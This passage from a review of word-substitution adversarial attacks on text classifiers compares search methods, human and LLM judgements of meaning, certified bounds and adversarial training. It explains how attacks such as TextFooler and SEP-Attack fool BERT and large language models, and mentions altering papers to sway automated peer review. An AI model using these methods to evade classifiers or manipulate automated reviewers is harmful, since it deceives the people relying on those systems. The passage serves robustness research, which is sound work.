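Neither search reliably chose the better word. In a description of a rash, greedy search changed "knees" to "hips", which moves the rash to another part of the body, while the genetic algorithm changed "covered" to "encompassed". In a tweet about guessing words, greedy search harmlessly changed "good job" to "nice job", while the genetic algorithm produced "you strike the two top words".

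## Whether people still read the same meaning

A changed text can satisfy all of an attack's constraints and still mean something different to a reader. Only human raters can determine whether the meaning has changed, and their answers depend heavily on what researchers ask them.

### Four questions for raters

Researchers have asked raters whether a changed text keeps its label, whether it keeps its meaning, whether it is grammatical, and whether it looks altered. Morris and colleagues use Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to show that a text can pass one of the last three tests and fail another. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. Changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar, but the meaning is still clear. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but may make a reader suspect tampering,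 because "gonna" dates from the nineteenth century.

Changing a word can also alter a text's meaning without changing its correct label. "A terrible comedy" and "a terrible thriller" describe different films, but both are negative. Less often, a change preserves the meaning but alters the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would have this effect.

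### How the wording affects the ratings

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of their adversarial film reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how similar 100 changed reviews were to their originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, although the average is much closer to the midpoint of 2.5 than to 1.

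Morris and colleagues asked crowdworkers a more direct question about the same attack and about TextFooler. The workers saw each original beside its changed version, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum Morris and colleagues propose.

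The 92.3% and the 2.70 are compatible, since a review can lose part of its meaning and still be clearly negative. The similarity and meaning ratings are harder to reconcile. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), similarity comes to 59 and meaning to about 43. The raters and texts differed, but part of the gap may also come from how the question was worded. Morris and colleagues explain that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. For example, TextFooler turned a review's praise into a complaint by replacing two words, changing "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" to "a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots".

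Raters also disagreed about meaning. On average, only about half of the ten raters chose the most common of the five answers, so small differences between average ratings deserve little weight.

### Grammar and suspicion

Morris and colleagues counted grammatical errors with LanguageTool, a rule-based checker. It found more errors in the changed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the number of times "a" came before a plural rose from 20 to 294, as in "a grates, lanky flick".

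In a test of suspicion, raters saw a mix of original MR sentences and TextFooler's versions and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 57.0% of the altered sentences and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals.

### A stricter TextFooler

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the labels people give. Morris and colleagues tested how often it would succeed if its constraints matched human judgement, using two further surveys to set the thresholds.

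In their first survey, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked them to rate whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embedding and chose 0.9 as the minimum. With that limit, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99, and ten people rated each of 100 examples per level. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The 0.98 threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder, so it isn't comparable with the limits for the Universal Sentence Encoder. The stricter attack also rejects any change that adds an error detected by LanguageTool.

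The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT before and after these changes.

| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

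Meaning ratings rose to about 4, and raters' accuracy at spotting altered MR sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The search method did not change, so the constraints account for nearly all of the drop in attack success.

Morris and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time to find out which mattered most.

| Constraints in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
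| No grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| No sentence-similarity limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| No word-similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the effect. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that the average word has fewer than one neighbour at a similarity of 0.9. The grammar check made little difference, perhaps because the other two limits had already removed most of the ungrammatical swaps.

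Despite the low success rates, BERT may still be vulnerable on the other 86% of IMDB reviews, because a threshold set by average ratings also rejects some good substitutes. For example, TextFooler flipped BERT's label on a lukewarm review that said "this could be a passable date film" by changing "passable" to "presentable". Many readers would accept that substitute, but the stricter version found no successful change. The attacks that pass the threshold can be convincing. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned BERT's label from negative to positive.

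### Success rates adjusted for validity

Multiplying an attack's success rate by its validity gives the share of texts for which it found an example that fools the model but keeps the same label for human readers. Zang and colleagues report both figures for SST-2. For each attack, they sampled 200 adversarial examples, asked three crowdworkers to label each one, and took the majority vote.

They also tested a version of the 2018 genetic attack with looser limits. It considered 20 neighbours per word instead of eight, doubled the maximum embedding distance to 1, and kept ten candidates after language-model filtering instead of four.

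| Victim model | Attack | Success | Validity | Success × validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Genetic | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49% |
| BERT | Genetic, loosened | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47% |
| BERT | Greedy with WordNet | 64.6% | 66.5% | 43% |
| BERT | Particle swarm with sememes | 91.2% | 72.0% | 66% |
| LSTM | Genetic | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44% |
| LSTM | Genetic, loosened | 90.3% | 59.5% | 54% |
| LSTM | Greedy with WordNet | 73.3% | 72.0% | 53% |
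| LSTM | Particle swarm with sememes | 93.8% | 70.5% | 66% |

Loosening the genetic attack's rules raised its success rate against BERT by 17 points but did not raise the adjusted rate. Against the LSTM, the adjusted rate rose by about 10 points, so looser rules can produce more valid examples as well as more invalid ones. The swarm attack still has the higher success rate after the adjustment in both cases.

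With 200 texts, a validity of 72% has a margin of error of about six points. Zang and colleagues found no significant differences in validity between the three standard attacks. All three had significantly lower validity than unaltered text, and the loosened attack had significantly lower validity than the swarm attack.

The raters' labels matched the official ones for only 90.0% of unaltered sentences, so some of the altered sentences that seemed invalid reflect ordinary disagreement. If raters mislabel one sentence in ten whether or not it has changed, an observed validity of 72.0% corresponds to a true validity of 77.5%, since 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.1 = 0.72. The swarm's adjusted rate against BERT would then be about 71% instead of 66%.

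The adjusted rate also counts only the example the attack returned. A search usually stops at its first success, so if that text is invalid, a valid one may still exist elsewhere in the search space.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Most attacks were published with only a small human study, or none. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy counted two participants for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, and none for the improved genetic algorithm of Wang and colleagues (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023). Their own survey had 378 participants and covered nine attacks on DistilBERT, using film and service reviews of up to 50 words.

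Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, without knowing which was which. For each, they labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and decided whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared four altered texts with the originals and rated from 1 (no) to 4 (yes) whether the changes had added grammatical errors and whether they had preserved the meaning.

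| Attack | Label kept | Looks altered | Errors added | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov (greedy, 2018) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic, version by Jia and colleagues | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
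| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | | |

CLARE added the fewest errors but kept the label little more than half the time. BAE's results were similar. Both rely on a masked language model, which favours fluent text over the original meaning. Kuleshov's attack kept the label almost as often as unaltered text did, but participants thought its changes lost much of the meaning.

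The participants' suspicion conflicts with the results of Zang and colleagues, who found no significant difference in naturalness between adversarial and original sentences. The choice of texts probably explains part of the conflict. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to cover perturbation rates evenly up to 40%, and suspicion rose with the share of words changed. About two-thirds of the swarm texts that participants saw in isolation had more than 25% of their words changed, and the original swarm attack would have discarded these. The 68.5% therefore overstates how suspicious that attack's usual output looks. Perturbation rate had no significant effect on validity, however, so the choice of texts is less of a problem for the 63.5%.

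Alterations are also easier to find in short texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), participants searched whole academic papers for changes made by an attack to influence automated peer review. They had difficulty locating synonym swaps even when they knew the paper contained some.

The survey's conclusion that bad grammar doesn't arouse suspicion looks unsafe. Dyrmishi and colleagues base it on their finding that participants reported more grammatical errors in the altered texts they took for human writing. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, and the analysis seems to have counted "yes" as a report of errors. If so, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, as one would expect. This reading would also make CLARE's texts the most grammatical of any attack's in both parts of the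 survey, whereas the published results give them the most errors in one part and the fewest in the other.

Judging every substitution separately is a much stricter test. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) collected human ratings of single word swaps and used them to estimate how often complete attacks preserve meaning. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the examples from four attacks on BERT do not preserve it. The 96% to 99% range is possible even if many individual swaps do preserve meaning. If each swap independently had a 50% chance of preserving meaning, all five swaps would do so in only 3% of texts with five swaps. Many of the other texts would still keep their label, so this result is compatible with a validity of around 70%.

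### What different attackers need

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an invalid or unnatural text is no real threat if a person has to read it. Hate speech that no longer sounds hateful has failed its purpose, and an awkwardly worded phishing email makes its reader suspicious.

Some attackers can tolerate awkward wording, though. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a pirated PDF to get it past a filter. The people who download it know it was altered and don't mind, as long as the meaning survives. Someone submitting a plagiarised paper also needs sound grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation, and six of their nine attacks were Pareto-optimal across their criteria. For a researcher who only wants to find a classifier's mistakes, it is enough that the text's correct label stays the same.

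This reply does little to defend the high success rates of attacks that are said to preserve meaning. When Morris and colleagues dropped the grammar check from the stricter TextFooler, its success rate rose by less than two points on each of the four datasets in the table. The limits on changes in meaning were what kept the success rate low, and the PDF uploader needs to preserve meaning too. An attacker who only needs to change the label has much more freedom, so TextFooler can look strong by that standard but weak when the meaning must also stay the same.

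### When people write the attacks

Algorithms may produce poor rewordings because they don't understand the text. To test this, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDB. The participants could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each attempt they saw the model's new confidence. Coloured highlighting showed how much the model relied on each word.

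Four algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews, and a separate group rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results. The query averages below cover only successful examples that kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Success | Sentiment kept | Queries | Texts with added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
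| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

People kept the sentiment less often than any of the algorithms did. Multiplying success rate by validity gives 28% for people, 33% for the genetic attack, 35% for BAE, 82% for the swarm and 92% for TextFooler. People's successful examples didn't differ significantly in naturalness from the algorithms'. The rules were clearly hard to follow, because the same people had succeeded 86% of the time in a practice task that didn't require them to preserve meaning or grammar.

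People's efficiency is impressive but somewhat overstated, because the count leaves out the queries needed to produce the highlighting, about one per word. The highlighting gave people the word ranking that TextFooler has to use queries to compute. The algorithms could also continue for thousands of queries after a person would have given up.

The validity figures may be too high for all five attackers, because Mozes and colleagues excluded 80 texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly in the middle of the scale. These could include reviews that had lost their sentiment altogether. Length also helps a review keep its original sentiment. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest movies", and raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was negative.

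In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model freely paraphrased statements to fool a classifier. Other participants then rated how realistically each version followed from a summary, which avoids the problem of asking whether two texts look similar. They rated the language model's versions as highly as the originals but the human versions lower, so people drifted from the original meaning even when they could rephrase whole sentences. The researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated human versions, or 24% of those remaining at that stage, and none of the model's.

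### Language models as judges of meaning

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to use inside a search, and the usual automatic scores can be badly wrong. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* did well on automatic measures in a competition, but human raters found that only 7% of a sample of its texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of the sample came from attacks on a model trained to resist them, and fooling that model probably required more drastic changes.

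Researchers now often use a large language model to judge the meaning instead. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions so that language models would give answers unsupported by the documents they were given. They accepted a rewording only if a judge model rated each version of the question as following from the other. The test must check both directions because "a girl is running" implies "a kid is running", but the reverse isn't true.

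Studies usually report the agreement between judges as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters when almost every text gets the same verdict. If two raters each accept 90% of texts, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

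People don't always agree on whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning, so they set a modest standard for a model to match. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) used a language model to rewrite false claims. Raters agreed perfectly on whether the new claims were coherent, but on whether the meaning was the same, they scored 0.610 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters.

*Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive models are to the wording of a prompt, used GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.678 against 0.714 on a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements most. But it found only five failures in 2,400 changed prompts, too few to show how reliably a judge would catch the antonyms and wrong senses that attacks tend to introduce.

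An earlier comparison, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), did use the output of attacks. It had three teachers and the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 rate AG News texts from TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. The model's ratings were higher than the teachers' for every attack, by 1.2 to 1.5 points for fluency and 0.5 to 1.4 for meaning. For PWWS, the teachers' average for meaning was 1.85 and the model's was 3.21. Newer models may well give lower ratings, but this shows that a model can rate the texts that attacks produce too highly.

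The wording problem also arises when models judge the texts. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label each adversarial text and, separately, indicate whether the text was fully understood. For their LBA attack on AG News, GPT-4o gave 87.4% of the texts their original label but marked only 15.5% as fully understood. A judge that checks only the label would accept many texts that are hard to understand. On MR, GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts, close to the 70.4% for human volunteers, although the volunteers labelled texts generated with a larger query budget.

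A judge used inside a search also gets harder cases than a random sample contains. Suppose a search finds 100 texts that fool the victim model, 90 of which have changed their meaning, and the judge is right about 90% of the texts of each kind. It wrongly accepts nine of the 90 and correctly accepts nine of the other ten, so half of the accepted texts are invalid. The share could be higher if the search uses the judge's verdicts to choose its next attempt, because it can then move toward texts that the judge wrongly accepts. One of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues adapted uses a judge's verdicts to choose its next attempt.

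## What the attacks show about making models robust

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can give the model the changed text and see the wrong answer. If an attack fails, the model may still have a weakness, because the search can miss a text that works, as plain greedy search does on "a terrible film".

An attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is. For a given set of substitutes and constraints,

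attack success rate ≤ share of correctly classified inputs for which some allowed text fools the model

After-attack accuracy is likewise an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under every allowed change. Either bound can be far from the true value. In the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, particle swarm search with HowNet substitutes succeeded against BERT on MR 28.8 percentage points more often than ranked greedy search did. A developer who ran only the greedy search would have missed a weakness in at least that share of the sentences.

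The bound holds only within the search space. A model that withstands every synonym swap may still fail on misspellings. And if the constraints allow edits that change a text's meaning, the success rate can exceed the share of inputs that have a valid adversarial example.

### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They used a method called interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on the model's output for all allowed combinations of substitutes at once:

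1. For each word, take the vectors of the original and all its substitutes, and note the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. For each unit in the next layer, work out the lowest and highest value it could take if its inputs were anywhere in their ranges.
3. Repeat this for every layer up to the output.
4. If the true class wins even in the worst case, no allowed combination can change the label.

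Suppose a simple model gives each word a number, adds the numbers, and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. "Terrible" counts −3, "dreadful" −2.5, "awful" −2, "film" 0.5, "movie" 1 and "a" 0. The highest possible total is −2 + 1 = −1, so the model calls the original and all five changed texts negative. In a longer review, each extra word adds only one more range to check, although the number of possible texts multiplies.

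The limits are exact here because the model only adds. In a deeper network they are usually too pessimistic. If one unit outputs x and another outputs −x, with x between 0 and 1, their sum is always 0. The method treats the two units as independent, however, and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such slack can build up from layer to layer, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that the model is vulnerable. The two methods together bracket the true value:

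certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy

The table shows both ends of this range for three kinds of training, with the genetic attack providing the upper end.

| Training | CNN, IMDB | LSTM, IMDB | Model that sums word vectors, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1–7.9% | 0.0–6.9% | 2.3–40.5% |
| With randomly changed copies | 0.3–35.2% | 0.0–33.0% | 7.7–68.5% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2–75.0% | 63.0–64.7% | 72.7–75.0% |

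The range is narrow only for models that Jia and colleagues trained to keep it narrow. Their training minimises

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest loss that the bounds allow

where κ sets how much weight robustness gets. The boxes start small and grow during training. A CNN that trained with full-sized boxes from the start lost five points of certified accuracy. An extra layer also learns to rearrange the word vectors so that each word's substitutes fit into a tight box. Without that arrangement, no CNN got above 52.2% on the development set.

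The four randomly changed copies of each training text helped much less on IMDB. Even 64 copies per text did not make the CNN highly robust, because they cover only a tiny part of the search space.

Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The robust CNN reached only 86% on its own training reviews, less than the normal CNN scored on new ones, and making the network larger didn't help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. Once the model was trained, though, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack.

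The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, not inserted or deleted words. A certified model must also give the original answer for every text the list allows, including texts with bad substitutes. If the list for an SNLI sentence allows "girl" in place of "kid", the model has to give the wrong answer whenever that swap changes the correct one.

Interval bounds don't scale to BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with the depth of the network. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) therefore gives no usable figure for them. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. In the same comparison, SAFER, an older method that adds random noise to the words, gained some robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%. More recent work on certificates against word substitution includes *S-GBT*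 (2026).

### Training on the examples that attacks find

Adversarial training is a simpler defence that works with any model. Developers attack the model, add the texts that fool it to the training data with their original labels, and train again. Early experiments gave mixed results on whether this helps.

Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial examples to the IMDB training set and retrained their LSTM from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added examples correctly but was no harder to attack on test reviews. The researchers attribute this to the diversity of the genetic algorithm's texts. The added set was also small, equal to 4% of the 25,000 training reviews.

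Zang and colleagues added 692 examples, a tenth of the SST-2 training set, and retrained a bidirectional LSTM. The table shows each attack's success rate before retraining, then the change in percentage points after retraining with examples from each source.

| Attack | Before | Genetic examples | Greedy examples | Swarm examples | Valid swarm examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 67.7% | −2.6 | −0.6 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
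| Greedy with WordNet | 73.3% | −2.7 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.5 |
| Particle swarm with sememes | 93.8% | −1.1 | 0.0 | −2.9 | −4.3 |

All the gains are small. In the best case, the swarm still succeeded on about 89.5% of the sentences. Zang and colleagues write that the swarm's examples protect better than the other attacks' examples, but they protected slightly worse against the greedy attack (3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the greedy attack's own examples).

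For the last column, Zang and colleagues picked 692 valid examples by hand, and these helped more than unselected ones in every row. An invalid example enters the training data with the wrong label. They measured 70.5% validity for the swarm's attacks on this model, so about 200 of 692 unselected examples would have wrong labels.

Jin and colleagues reported larger gains when they retrained BERT with TextFooler examples. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. If accuracy on unaltered MR sentences stayed at 86.0%, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 78.3%. TextFooler also had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%.

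Morris and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain on MR. They added either 7,382 examples from TextFooler or 825 from their stricter version, and trained BERT five times on each dataset with different random starting points. Neither set changed robustness significantly. Because results varied widely between the five runs and between stages of the same run, Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance. TextFooler's examples also lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences, while the stricter examples raised it slightly despite being far fewer.

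### Making new examples during training

All four experiments added to the training data a fixed set of examples found by attacking a model before retraining it. The retrained model may resist those texts and still have other weaknesses that a new search would find. The remedy is to repeat the attack during training, which requires a search that makes few queries. TextFooler makes an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million queries.

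Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed the A2T attack for this purpose. It is a ranked greedy search that takes word importance from the gradient:

importance(w) = sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient for w's vector

One forward and one backward pass give this number for every word, whereas TextFooler needs a query per word. A2T also looks up the embedding neighbours in advance and checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, which uses a tenth of the memory of the usual encoder. Before each pass through the training data, A2T makes new examples equal to only 20% of that data. Making more did not further improve robustness on IMDB.

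A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, and TextFooler took 17,268. Switching TextFooler to gradient ranking cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so most of A2T's time saving comes from gradient ranking. Yoo and Qi needed 4,000 adversarial examples per pass, a fifth of their 20,000 training reviews. At these speeds, generating them on the same hardware would take at least 6.7 hours with A2T and 19.2 with TextFooler, and failed attacks would add to both times.

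They trained BERT normally for one pass and with A2T examples for three more. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of each of five attacks, first against the normal model and then against the A2T-trained one.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 to 12.7 | 20.9 to 13.2 | 25.4 to 11.5 | 53.3 to 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 to 66.0 | 91.6 to 90.6 | 55.9 to 57.9 | 97.5 to 92.2 |
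| PWWS | 87.5 to 70.9 | 82.1 to 80.4 | 67.9 to 65.4 | 98.5 to 97.5 |
| BAE | 60.5 to 46.7 | 52.6 to 51.5 | 37.8 to 34.4 | 76.7 to 75.9 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 to 16.5 | 81.6 to 73.2 | 40.3 to 26.4 | 92.1 to 89.1 |

(The swarm's 43.8% on IMDB is far below the 98.7% that Zang and colleagues reported, so the set-ups must differ.)

The training worked well against A2T and fairly well against other attacks on IMDB. On MR and SNLI it did little against the others, probably because A2T's strict constraints keep it from producing many texts that the other attacks can reach. These results partly explain the earlier disagreement. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler on MR, where even repeated attacks during training lowered TextFooler's success rate by only one point. The 19-point drop on IMDB suggests that Alzantot and colleagues saw no gain there because they used few examples and never renewed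 them, although their victim model was an LSTM.

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on stored examples that had fooled a normally trained BERT. On IMDB it classified 94.0% of the TextFooler examples correctly, yet a new TextFooler search still fooled it on 66.0% of reviews. On MR the two figures were 57.6% and 90.6%. Testing a defence on stored examples can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

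A2T slightly raised accuracy on unaltered text on three of the four datasets, whereas interval bounds lowered it. A version that took its substitutes from a masked language model lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.3% to 87.9%, which Yoo and Qi blame on substitutes that change the meaning. They suspect that these substitutes also explain why RoBERTa, usually the more accurate model, looked more vulnerable than BERT to this version of the attack (on IMDB, the attack success rates were 81.5% for RoBERTa and 76.6% for BERT). If a swap turns "good" into "bad", an accurate model should change its answer, but the experiment counts the change as a successful attack.

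### Whether an example fools a second model

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the search never queried. Jin and colleagues tested this with TextFooler examples and found weak transfer on IMDB. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the examples made for a CNN, compared with 90.9% of ordinary reviews. The strongest transfer on IMDB was from the LSTM to the CNN, whose accuracy fell from 89.2% to 74.9%. On the short sentences of SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 67.7% on examples made for one older model and to 59.3% on examples made for another.

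Jin and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that examples made for BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. On IMDB, the CNN correctly classified 84.1% of the examples made for BERT but a considerably smaller share of those made for the LSTM.

Zang and colleagues tested examples made for BERT on the bidirectional LSTM, and vice versa. The swarm's examples transferred best in five of six comparisons. BERT correctly classified 75.8% of those made for the LSTM on IMDB, 64.7% on SST-2 and 59.5% on SNLI. But invalid examples inflate the apparent transfer. On SST-2, 29.5% of the swarm's examples for the LSTM were invalid. If BERT gave these the same labels as people did, they would account for most of its 35.3% error rate even though those labels were correct.

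A search can also aim for transfer directly. The attack in *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses four substitute models together and looks for texts that lower this score:

score = weighted sum over the models of [p(true class) − p(strongest other class)]

The attack changes more words than its limit allows, then undoes the least useful changes, and repeats this with different weights. It keeps the texts that still score well when a few words change again, because these should depend less on the quirks of the four models. It sends only these texts, at most ten, to the victim model.

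With ten queries, the attack fooled BERT on 70.2% of MR sentences and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. TextFooler examples made on the same four models fooled it on 19.1% and 37.4%. When TextFooler attacked BERT directly with 100 queries, it succeeded on 47.1% and 7.1%, but the IMDB figure is misleadingly low because 100 queries aren't enough to rank the words of an average review.

In the same experiments, training BERT on HotFlip examples again gave uneven protection against other attacks. SEP-Attack's success rate fell from 58.8% to 33.3% on AG News and from 99.1% to 85.4% on IMDB, but DeepWordBug's rose from 23.5% to 27.0% on AG News and from 16.5% to 22.3% on IMDB.

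### Large language models as classifiers

*SEP-Attack* also tests its word substitutions on three large language models. The table compares these models with BERT. After-attack accuracy can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Victim model | AG News: accuracy | Attack success | After-attack accuracy | Yelp: accuracy | Attack success | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 38.3% | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6.8% |
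| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.6% | 38.7% | 50.0% | 94.2% | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.8% | 93.6% | 72.9% | 25.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 55.8% | 95.0% | 64.4% | 33.8% |

All three language models were less accurate than BERT on unaltered text and more accurate after the attack. That doesn't prove they are more robust. The four substitute models included RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are closely related to BERT, so the search may have found texts that work better against BERT. A search that queried the language models directly could well succeed more often.

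In direct attacks, large language models were sometimes harder to fool than BERT and sometimes easier. Liang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 was harder to fool than BERT on four of five datasets when fine-tuned, but easier on four of five without fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues fooled a version of GPT-4o mini about half as often as BERT on Yelp reviews, but fooled Vicuna slightly more often than BERT on the short MR sentences.

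Larger models trained for general use seem somewhat harder to fool with word swaps, especially in long reviews, but they are far from immune. The models in these tests date from 2022 to 2025 and most are small, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The figures also cover only word swaps, and a model's resistance to misspellings may be quite different.

Other attacks have a language model write the changed text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested this approach on GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, using another language model to check that the text stayed similar. Success depended heavily on the ability of the model that wrote the text. A classifier that withstands such an attack today may therefore fail when a more capable model becomes available.

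Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* how researchers now also apply evolutionary search to prompts for generative models. According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), most defences were developed for conventional text models such as sentence classifiers, and researchers have done comparatively little to certify the robustness of large generative models.
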